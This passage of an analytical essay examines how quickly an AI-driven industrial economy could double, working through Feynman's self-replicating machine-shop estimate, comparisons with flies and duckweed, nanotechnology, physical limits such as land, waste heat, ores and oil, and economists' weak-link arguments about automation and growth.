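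Feynman starts with how long a human machinist would take to build all the tools in a full-sized shop. He takes the price of the tools, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as wages. That comes to about a year of work, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Shrinking the shop makes it five times as fast. The robot never sleeps, which gives another factor of four, but it is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time:

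1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

By the same reasoning, a full-sized robot shop would take about 25 weeks to copy itself. After a year, one shop would have become four, weighing 25 tonnes in total, while one Autofac would have become a thousand, weighing 50 tonnes. After two years, the shops would weigh 100 tonnes and the Autofacs 50,000 tonnes.

Small machines can't make large objects directly, but an Autofac could build a slightly larger one, which could build a larger one still. Feynman argues that it is best to do nearly all the copying at the smallest size and scale up at the end.

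Shrinking doesn't help every part of production. In a comment to Binder, whose model keeps factories at their present size, Feynman listed ovens, the spread of heat and electric motors as exceptions. A small oven loses heat faster because it has more surface for each kilogram inside it, and smaller motors have to be larger relative to the machines they drive. Size affects different parts of construction differently, which Feynman called "a mess", and he asked Binder, as the better economist, to work out the best split between tiny and full-sized production. Feynman settled on shrinking by a factor of five because going much smaller would require watchmakers' techniques.

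The energy figures are at least consistent. An Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, or 60 watts per kilogram, which is 6 to 60 times what the commenter gives for ordinary equipment. Over five weeks, it uses about 180 MJ for each kilogram of new machine, more than the 100 MJ typically needed to make a kilogram of industrial equipment. The estimate therefore assumes that small machines can use much more power for their weight, not that they take much less energy to make.

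Whether AI can run such a shop unattended is less certain. A commenter under Feynman's post had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to do some of the work, and some cells needed frequent attention. Feynman would let the AI ask humans occasional questions, but these would have to become rarer as the Autofacs multiplied. Better AI has probably made this part of the plan easier since 2024.

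The supplies are a bigger difficulty. By weight, the supplies an Autofac needs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including the electronics. Feynman took these proportions from the American economy as a whole. He imagines putting one Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and having a billion three years later. Early on, the Autofacs would build windmills and a steelworks. After that, each would need only a one-kilogram "starter pack".

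The last doubling, from half a billion to a billion, would require 500 million starter packs in five weeks, each containing the electronics for a robot and several machine tools. The world's factories have only about 5 million industrial robots. Another commenter under Feynman's post argued that the bought-in parts, which engineers in this field call "vitamins", account for a far larger share of the effort than of the weight. The commenter thought an Autofac with bought-in electronics was already technically feasible, but not competitive with ordinary manufacturing. Feynman agreed that the vitamins are much more valuable per kilogram than steel.

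The steelworks and windmills would also have to multiply. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical furnace holds a cubic metre of molten steel, because a smaller batch would cool too quickly. One such steelworks could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so few would be needed. Power is more of a problem. If windmills took half a year to generate the energy used to build them, as turbines did in the Brazilian study mentioned earlier, the power supply couldn't double in less than about four months.

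Five weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for metalworking alone, which is one of the quickest parts of industry to copy. In Binder's tables, full-sized machine-tool manufacturing already has a payback time of about a month when everything else is available. Feynman's design doesn't show that chip plants or power stations could be copied as quickly.

### Flies, rats and duckweed

Forethought uses living things to estimate that physical industry could eventually double in days or weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. They look at animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense. Fruit flies can double in about a day and rats in about six weeks. The rat figure comes from an Indian school biology textbook.

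The fruit-fly figure holds up. At 29°C, an egg takes seven days to become an adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If half of them are female and none die, the lag equation for construction gives

*g* = 50 × exp(−7*g*),

with *g* per day. The solution is 0.63, a doubling time of 1.1 days. Flies can double several times while an egg matures because each female lays so many eggs. She can do this because an egg is tiny and the larva finds its own food, whereas a half-built steelworks can't finish building itself.

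Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought treat doubling times of days or weeks as the limit on speed. One reader objected that evolution may not have produced the fastest possible design. The reader argued that vehicles can outrun cheetahs, and a superintelligent designer might similarly improve on a fly population that doubles in a day. Freitas and Merkle think it likely that molecular machines could eventually replicate 10 to 100 times as efficiently as organisms of the same size, though they would use more power for their weight. But the molecular assembler they designed would replicate at least a thousand times more slowly than living things of its size.

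The reader is right that biology doesn't set a maximum, but flies may be a poor comparison for factories. They don't make steel, chips or power lines, and they eat food that other organisms have already made. The commenter who proposed the replication-time formula estimated that building an animal from such food takes around 1 MJ per kilogram, a hundredth of the figure for machinery. At 10 watts per kilogram, a machine that needed so little energy to build could copy itself in 28 hours, about as fast as a fruit fly. Ready-made food could therefore explain the whole difference in replication speed between flies and factories, even if flies aren't better designed.

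Davidson replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. Wolffia, a rootless duckweed the size of a pinhead, can double in as little as a day, according to the Salk Institute (2021). The commenter cited measured doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days for duckweeds in general, and argued that growth is easy for them. They float, so they need no stems or woody supports, and nearly every cell either captures light or absorbs nutrients. They take in carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts from their surroundings, while industry has to crush and melt rock, which takes much more energy. Duckweed is also mostly water, which it doesn't have to make.

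Duckweed can double in a few days on sunlight, which weakens the claim that fast growth always depends on eating other organisms. But it doesn't show that anything can turn ore into motors that fast. 80,000 Hours, summarising Carl Shulman's views, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same comparison. It suggests that because some complex organisms replicate in days, a machine economy copying itself every few months "could be a conservative estimate".

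Another commenter proposed breeding something that multiplies like fruit flies, then merging the animals into large working bodies, much as a caterpillar's tissues become a butterfly. These "biorobots" could build mines and factories without a worldwide supply chain. They might solve the labour problem if AI could control them, though Davidson and Hadshar note that nobody can program a fruit fly the way they program a computer. But robots are already among the cheapest things a growing economy has to copy, and the mines and factories would still take just as long to build.

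### Nanotechnology and doubling in days

Forethought uses "nanotechnology" to mean very small machines that can build a wide range of objects. In the most ambitious version, these machines put each atom or molecule in its planned place. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss nanotechnology as the last of three stages, after AI-directed human labour and self-replicating factories. They also discuss the case for doubling every week.

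Doubling in days depends on this last stage. The Autofac takes five weeks even with bought-in electronics, and the fastest version of Binder's solar design takes just over nine days to double while supplying nothing but power. By contrast, Freitas and Merkle expect nanotechnology-based replicators to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. Twenty doublings, enough for a millionfold increase, would then take less than six hours. (Freitas and Merkle print two and a half days, apparently through a slip of a factor of ten.)

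The commenter who questioned the comparison with flies also doubted that nanomachines would replicate so fast. Small machines can shed heat quickly when they are far apart, but in a large pile the heat can escape only from the outside. If they copied themselves from living matter, they would run out of it and then have to process rock. Each one would also have to carry all the equipment for making another, whereas an excavator can rely on a separate oil refinery. These objections make a replication time of 1,000 seconds look doubtful for anything that has to cover a large area and start from ore, but they don't rule out nanomachines that replicate in days.

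How soon AI could develop nanotechnology is even less certain. One reader of Forethought's note suspected that a superintelligent system would need only one laboratory and a few days, which would make the earlier stages almost irrelevant. Daniel Kokotajlo defended a milder version of this view in an exchange with Davidson. He imagined superintelligent systems working out the theory first, then running only the experiments they needed, in parallel, in perhaps thousands of laboratories around the world. He put the chance that they could build such machines within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent.

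Kokotajlo mainly argued that nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution would have sounded just as wild beforehand, and people achieved them without superhuman help. That is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it is little evidence about whether three months would be enough, since both took years or decades. More laboratories would help if the experiments were independent, but often each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Elsewhere in the discussion, Davidson suggested that researchers may learn more from experiments done one after another than from the same number done at once.

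Davidson also calculated how fast an AI company's physical capital would have to double for the company to outgrow the rest of the world before its rivals caught up. A company that started with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead would need to double it every month, reaching $512 trillion. He thought capital probably would not double that fast immediately after AI could do all human work. He later called doubling times of a few months more plausible than he had first thought, and described a scenario in which a company has $250 billion of capital, a six-month lead, and robots that double in number monthly at first and then faster. To reach the same $512 trillion, that company would need 11 doublings in six months, or one about every two and a half weeks on average. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail.

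Chip-making was one of his reasons. He expected a company that tried to replace the lithography firm ASML to lose many months even with superintelligent help, because ASML had built its factories from years of its suppliers' output. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for parts, and so build its own machines in less than six months. Even if Kokotajlo is right, six months is a long time for an economy that is supposed to double in weeks.

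Nanomachines would also need a power supply. Even if they could make the panels in Binder's 1,000-kilometre solar design without using any energy, the system's energy payback time would fall only from 10.4 days to 8.6, because the batteries, cables and lines would still take energy to make. The system couldn't double in less than six days, and with factories and delays it would probably take around two weeks. Doubling faster would require putting industry beside the panels and shutting it down at night, or finding a much lighter way to store and move electricity.

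## How many doublings could the Earth support?

Industry on Earth could double its energy use about eight more times, to roughly 300 times today's level. That would require covering all the land with solar panels, so the practical limit is probably lower. Land, sunlight, heat and ore limit how large industry can get, regardless of how fast it doubles, which is limited by building times and energy payback times. An economy that grows faster would therefore reach the size limit sooner, but after the same number of doublings.

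### Land and sunlight

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. By Binder's figures, solar panels on all the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 TW. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(6,000 / 18) = 8.4.

All the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 174,000 TW, which is 13.2 doublings above current energy use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the lower limit in about eight years and this one in about 13. If it doubled every two weeks, it would reach them in about four months and six months.

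Both limits rest on generous assumptions. The 6,000 TW figure assumes that Binder's plastic-film panels cover all land, including farms, forests, cities and Antarctica, and deliver 40 watts per square metre everywhere, as if every place were as sunny as a good site. Covering a tenth of the land would allow only five doublings. The higher limit assumes that panels catch all the sunlight and waste none of it. Covering both land and oceans with Binder's film would supply at most about 20,000 TW, enough for ten doublings.

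Industry could also grow by using less energy to make each machine, but better chemistry might cut that energy by only a factor of two to four, which would allow one or two more doublings.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Heat from fossil or nuclear fuel adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra energy into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts, almost 70 times as much.

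A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring waste heat to 4 watts per square metre. Climate scientists usually put the effect of doubling carbon dioxide at a little under 4 watts, so the two would warm the Earth by about the same amount. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming is

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1].

Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). Waste heat of 4 watts per square metre would warm the Earth by 1.2°C.

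That is probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Climate scientists expect doubled carbon dioxide to cause about 3°C of warming once the feedbacks have taken effect, and 4 watts of waste heat should eventually cause about as much. The oceans would delay the full warming by decades, so an economy that doubled every two weeks would reach this level of energy use long before most of the warming occurred.

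A hundredfold rise in energy use takes only 6.6 doublings, and a few more would be disastrous. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates that waste heat would warm the Earth by 7°C at 12,000 TW and by 12°C at 22,000 TW. These levels are 9.4 and 10.3 doublings away. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6°C could cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could leave large areas uninhabitable for people.

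*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets a much looser limit, the point at which waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Its equation puts that point more than 14 doublings away. The equation leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, though, and Balbi and Lingam's formula puts boiling about one doubling sooner.

Forethought also mentions waste heat, but treats it as a danger only if the Earth produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. Waste heat would be dangerous well before that, at 12,000 TW, which is just 7 per cent of incoming sunlight.

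*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) also takes 7°C as the limit, counting greenhouse warming as well as waste heat. It concludes that an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would reach the limit within a few centuries at best, unless it could grow without using much more energy. Further growth would then have to happen in space. At 2 per cent, energy use doubles every 35 years, so 9.4 doublings take about 330 years, compared with about nine years for an economy that doubled every year.

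Solar power adds less heat because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels warm the planet only by reflecting less light than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30 per cent of the power they captured. They call this a lower bound because real panels turn only part of the light they absorb into electricity.

Binder's panels deliver about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on them as electricity. If they were perfectly black and covered ground that reflected 30 per cent of the light, they would add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. If they reflected only 10 percentage points less than the ground, they would add half a watt. Both figures are lower than for a nuclear plant, which releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. But even at half a watt, covering all the land would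 add about 6 watts per square metre, which is more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would add. Panels that reflected the infrared light they couldn't use would add less heat.

### Copper and its substitutes

Growth also uses up the best ores. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that the equipment needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the share of the ore that is metal. If the grade halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock. Smelting a tonne of metal still takes the same amount of equipment, because mills first bring all ore to a standard concentration.

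Copper is the most worrying of the metals that industry uses in bulk. The ore that miners worked contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and now averages about 0.5 per cent. In Chile, ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46 per cent. Almost all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining roughly that much again.

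In rock containing less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper mostly doesn't form its own minerals. Its atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, and miners would have to break down the rock chemically to get them out. This would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as getting the same amount of copper from copper minerals. The geologist Brian Skinner proposed this barrier in 1976. It applies to scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold, but not to iron or aluminium.

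The table shows Binder's estimates of how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would require as the economy grew, assuming no new technology or substitutes.

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for heat-resistant magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

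The tenfold figure for copper looks too optimistic. An economy ten times as large would need about 8 billion tonnes of copper if it used the metal as today's economy does. Geologists estimate 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain, including undiscovered deposits. So after about three doublings, industry would have to use much less copper per machine or start processing ordinary rock.

Industry could realistically use less copper because aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger than those wound with copper. Aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, so industry would run short of energy to smelt it long before it ran short of ore.

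Nickel has the worst spread of grades among nine metals in one study Binder cites. The richest tenth of its ore holds only 1.7 per cent of the metal, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for iron and zinc. But lumps of metal-rich rock on one part of the Pacific floor contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land (deposits that companies could mine profitably today). Nobody had mined the lumps commercially as of 2025, mainly because international rules were unfinished.

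Dysprosium is expensive because it occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium, but they store about a tenth as much energy, the usual measure of a magnet's strength, as magnets made with it.

### Materials for the solar panels

Binder's fast-growing solar power system would also run short of some elements. For each element, dividing world reserves by the amount the system needs per terawatt gives the size at which it would exhaust those reserves.

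| Element | World reserves (million tonnes) | Solar system that would use them all (TW) | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.19 at most | 60 | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 70 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 6.0 | 480 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 | 4.9 |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Iron | 87,000 | 3,200 | 7.5 |

Binder thinks that designers could do without caesium and that industry could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Binder also expects copper to run short only after panels cover most of the land, but that holds only if miners find and use nearly all the undiscovered copper. Known reserves would run out with less than a fifth of the land covered.

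None of these shortages looks impossible to get around. In an interview with Moorhouse, Binder argued that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth. Forethought agrees, pointing out that economies have always overcome shortages by using materials more efficiently, replacing them or mining them better. Something as capable as a robot can also be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements, as the human body is.

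The historical argument is weaker for a very fast economy because past substitutions happened while the world economy took decades to double. Engineers would have almost two years to replace caesium if solar power capacity doubled every year, but less than a month if it doubled every two weeks, and they would need the replacement factories ready by then.

### How much do poorer ores slow growth?

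Poorer ores would slow growth very little, because mining accounts for only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new capital. In Binder's model, the economy grows at 0.788 per year when plants run emergency hours, before accounting for construction delays. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.770 per year, and each doubling would take about a week longer. Binder expects the equipment needed to increase two- or threefold for these metals and about 1.5-fold for iron and other ores over the first several doublings. Together, these increases would lower growth by about 0.02 per year.

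Binder's test raises the equipment each mine needs by up to twentyfold, but mining ordinary rock would require a far larger increase. If the trend continued, a hundredfold increase for those four metals would lengthen the economy's doubling time from ten and a half months to about 13, and a thousandfold increase would lengthen it to a little over three years. These doubling times are probably too short because the test leaves each mine's energy use unchanged.

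Binder's estimates for individual metals leave out gold and silver, which the growth model groups with iron and other ores. A commenter who asked about the two metals roughly calculated that getting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The commenter accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but noted that gold is fairly important in electronics.

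This gap is real but probably not serious. Most gold goes into jewellery and bullion, so electronics firms could outbid other buyers and melt down existing stocks for a long time. Binder's solar panel uses no silver. A shortage would matter most if some chip or connector needed a metal with no good substitute, and nobody in this debate has checked whether any does.

### Oil, gas and coal

Fossil fuels are a bigger problem than metals because burning destroys them. People have already extracted about half of the 3.1 trillion barrels of oil that *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts as recoverable. Binder estimates that building today's capital took about 500 billion barrels, or about a third of the oil used so far. Vehicles, heating and chemical plants would also burn oil during the next doubling, which brings Binder's estimate of the total needed to between 700 billion and a trillion barrels.

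Binder concludes that creating the capital for an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the oil. By these figures, the oil would run out earlier, when the economy was two and a half to three times its present size. Oil shale might add 1 to 1.5 trillion barrels at very high cost, but even that would barely support a fivefold economy. A commenter pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, but would have to expand production enormously. Binder replied that the limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes.

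Natural gas would last longer because people have used only about 16 per cent of it. An economy ten times as large would bring that to 88 per cent. Coal would last longest, leaving aside its effect on the climate. But the easy seams near the surface would run out, and an economy of that size would need about four times as much equipment to mine each tonne.

The amount of equipment needed to extract oil and gas affects growth much more than the amount needed for metals. If extracting oil and gas took ten times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.788 to 0.410 per year, and the economy would double every 20 months. Solar power with four hours of batteries allows growth of 0.45 per year in the same model, so a planner who cared only about growth would switch to solar before extraction required that much equipment.

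### When are the ceilings too far away to matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, thought physical limits were very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century because the economy is "simply too far" from them. They define explosive growth as output growing by at least 30 per cent a year. They estimate that energy use could grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, since people use about 0.01 per cent of the energy in sunlight. Land leaves less room because towns and other built-up areas already cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which they treat as room for roughly a hundredfold expansion. Even without more efficient use of land or energy, a hundredfold expansion would allow growth of 30 per cent a year for almost 18 years.

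Elsewhere, Erdil and Besiroglu use figures that leave room for only about ten doublings of energy use instead of 13. Their figure for sunlight is about a quarter of the usual one, and their figure for energy use is twice Binder's. The difference hardly affects their argument, because ten doublings is still plenty for growth to become explosive.

The table shows how long the room would last at different speeds.

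| Limit | Doublings from 18 TW | If energy use grows 30 per cent a year | If it doubles yearly | If it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold rise in fossil or nuclear energy | 6.6 | 18 years | 7 years | 3 months |
| Solar panels on all land | 8.4 | 22 years | 8 years | 4 months |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 7°C | 9.4 | 25 years | 9 years | 4 months |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13.2 | 35 years | 13 years | 6 months |

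Erdil and Besiroglu are right that these limits can't stop explosive growth from starting. How soon the economy would reach them depends on its doubling time. An economy that doubled every five years would take more than 40 years to fill the land with panels, and would probably run into other problems first. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, the limits would end its growth on Earth within a few decades, well before 2100 if that growth started soon. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limits in about a decade, and one that doubled every two weeks would reach them in a few months.

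### A hundred trillion robots

Forethought estimates how many humanoid robots the Earth could hold from how many it could power. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If robots used 5 per cent of it and each ran on 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) of them, or more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Spread over all the land, each would have about 1.5 square metres.

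The estimate is high for three reasons. Five per cent of sunlight is 10,000 TW, more than Binder's panels could supply from all the land. Forethought also gives all of that power to the robots, leaving none for mines, smelters or computers. Binder's robots draw about a kilowatt each, ten times Forethought's figure, and at that rate the same supply would run only ten trillion of them.

Forethought uses the estimate to answer the objection that the Earth might fill up before robots could double quickly. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when it did the calculation, so reaching 10^14 would take about 30 doublings, a billionfold increase. Forethought starts with a doubling time of a year and assumes that it halves after every one to five doublings. It concludes that robots would be doubling in less than a day before they reached the limit, but if the doubling time halves only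 after every five doublings, it would still be about six days at the limit.

A bigger problem is that robots start from almost nothing, while power stations, mines and steelworks already use 18 TW and can double only 8.4 more times before solar panels cover the land. Many of the 30 robot doublings would just let the number of robots catch up with existing industry. The table applies Forethought's learning rates to both the robot and the industrial doublings, starting from a doubling time of one year.

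| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Robots after 30 doublings | All industry after 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than a second | 26 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 7.5 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3.7 months |

Even at the fastest learning rate, industry as a whole would still take slightly more than a day to double when it ran out of land. At the middle rate, reaching a doubling time of two weeks would require the 14 doublings calculated earlier, which is more than even the full supply of sunlight allows.

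The limit on size can therefore limit speed as well, if industry improves mainly by producing more. If the doubling time began at six months, which Binder thinks known methods might achieve, every figure in the last column would halve. AI researchers could also improve designs through simulation and small experiments, without waiting for industry to grow. An economy that doubled in days would have to get most of its speed that way, because industry would run out of room on Earth before production alone made it that fast.

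## Would human tasks, demand or regulation keep growth slow?

Economists who doubt an industrial explosion mostly cite human limits rather than physical ones such as ore or sunlight. Some jobs may always need a human, households may want to consume most of what the economy produces, and voters may refuse to let anyone build. Any of these could keep growth near its present rate for decades. But the best-developed objection, that human work will remain a bottleneck, no longer applies if machines can do every task in industry. The other two would then keep growth slow only if most of the world chose to consume that much or to block building.

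### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as having to complete many different tasks, where the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. Similarly, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, and better engines would not have saved it.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a housebuilder spends half its budget on design and half on construction. If D and C are the amounts of design and construction compared with today, and the elasticity is 0.5, output is

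Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/C).

If AI makes design ten times as plentiful and construction stays the same, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its old level. Even with unlimited design, output can at most double. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times as much design | Output with unlimited design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
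| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms swap labour for capital. They also note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

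Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks without limit. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of spending and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1 per cent. Office and other mental work accounts for about a third, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 19 per cent. (The paper prints 18.)

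Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that a later article by Jones gives the same 19 per cent for automating half of all inputs. The formula produces that figure if the elasticity is 0.2, so the later article seems to assume even tighter bottlenecks.

These gains are so small partly because the formula leaves the replaced workers idle. If all the office workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double and output would rise by 48 per cent instead of 19. If machines and buildings doubled too, output would be 2.4 times its old level.

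### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how quickly machines have taken over human tasks. They used an AI research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

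In the model, a firm switches a task to machines once they become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Higher output also funds more research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. Growth therefore speeds up, but the remaining human tasks limit how fast it can go.

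If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. The faster scenario assumes machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. In the March 2026 version, growth in this scenario approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040.

Jones (2026) presents newer simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May. The slow scenario changes very little, but growth in the fast one now reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in five to six years. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

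The historical estimates depend heavily on an AI tool's measurement of the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the tool overstated that pace by a factor of two, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

More fundamentally, past automation may not predict the effects of AI that can do nearly any job. If machines kept taking over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take about 170 years to fall from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. AI and robots would have to take over tasks 17 times as fast to do this in ten years. Even the faster scenario, with an initial rate of about 4 per cent a year, is far slower than the full automation that Binder assumes.

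Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) bases its reply mainly on this point. It predicts robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It argues that Jones and Tonetti's elasticity no longer matters once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. That is right if the robots arrive, but the forecast date extrapolates from progress on mental tasks to physical ones.

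In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Binder's, once machines do every task, output depends only on machines, which can produce more machines. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, income then becomes infinite before 2060. No real economy could achieve this, but it shows that weak links no longer restrain growth. The two models differ mainly in how long the last human tasks take to automate.

AI could still be dangerous even if growth stayed slow. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because damage to one essential link can disrupt everything that depends on it.

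### What if people must do one task in twenty?

Binder argues that needing humans for a few tasks would not prevent rapid growth, because workers freed from the other tasks could do them. Suppose 100 people work on 20 tasks, with five people on each. If machines take over 19 tasks, all 100 people can work on the last one and do 20 times as much of it as before. Output can then grow 20-fold, as long as the machines also do 20 times as much of the other tasks.

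Growing 20-fold takes

log₂(20) = 4.3 doublings.

An economy that doubled every year would use up its spare workers in a little over four years, and one that doubled every two weeks would do so in about nine weeks. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which the population grew or people got better at the remaining task, unless machines took over that task too. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year.

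Binder expects that people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold. If that growth takes four years, very capable AI might well have enough time to find a way, but nine weeks would leave little time to design, test and install a machine for a job that all earlier attempts had failed to automate.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines could never do 5 per cent of tasks, unlimited automation of the other 95 per cent would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 if the elasticity σ is 0.3. This again leaves out the workers who change jobs. Including them multiplies the result by another 20, to 72-fold, or 6.2 doublings. Binder's figure is lower because it assumes that extra machine work can't make up for any shortage of human work.

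But both calculations start from an economy in which people do everything. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people now do only 19 per cent of tasks. If 5 per cent of all tasks had to stay human, moving every worker into them would multiply the labour available for those tasks by 3.8, enough for slightly less than two doublings. For Binder's 20-fold growth, people could keep only about 1 per cent of all tasks, or one in twenty of those they do now.

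Workers would also need the right skills, and extra people don't always save time. If a human inspector needed a week to approve each new factory, hiring more inspectors would allow more approvals at once, but each factory would still wait a week. That delay would matter little in an economy that doubled every year, but an economy that doubled every two weeks would grow by 41 per cent during the wait.

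The effect on growth also depends on which tasks remain human. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that people may keep for decades include calming a dementia patient, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last two have much to do with building factories. When machines make goods cheap, services that need people become relatively expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Care, teaching and sport could therefore account for a growing share of spending without slowing steel production.

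For this reason, GDP could grow slowly even during an industrial explosion. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, an unlimited supply of goods that now make up a third of spending would raise GDP by only 19 per cent, even though that supply would include as many drones, power stations and robots as anyone wanted. Forecasts of modest GDP growth are therefore weak evidence against a rapid build-up of industry or weapons.

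### Would many small bottlenecks add up?

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), economist Matt Clancy and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI able to do most or all human work would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and Besiroglu put it at 65 per cent.

Clancy begins with a simple model in which machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks each year. The freed researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each gets 1 per cent more labour. But new ideas become harder to find, so each task also needs 1 per cent more work every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays steady at about 2 per cent. Growth explodes only if automation speeds up a great deal or machines take over every task.

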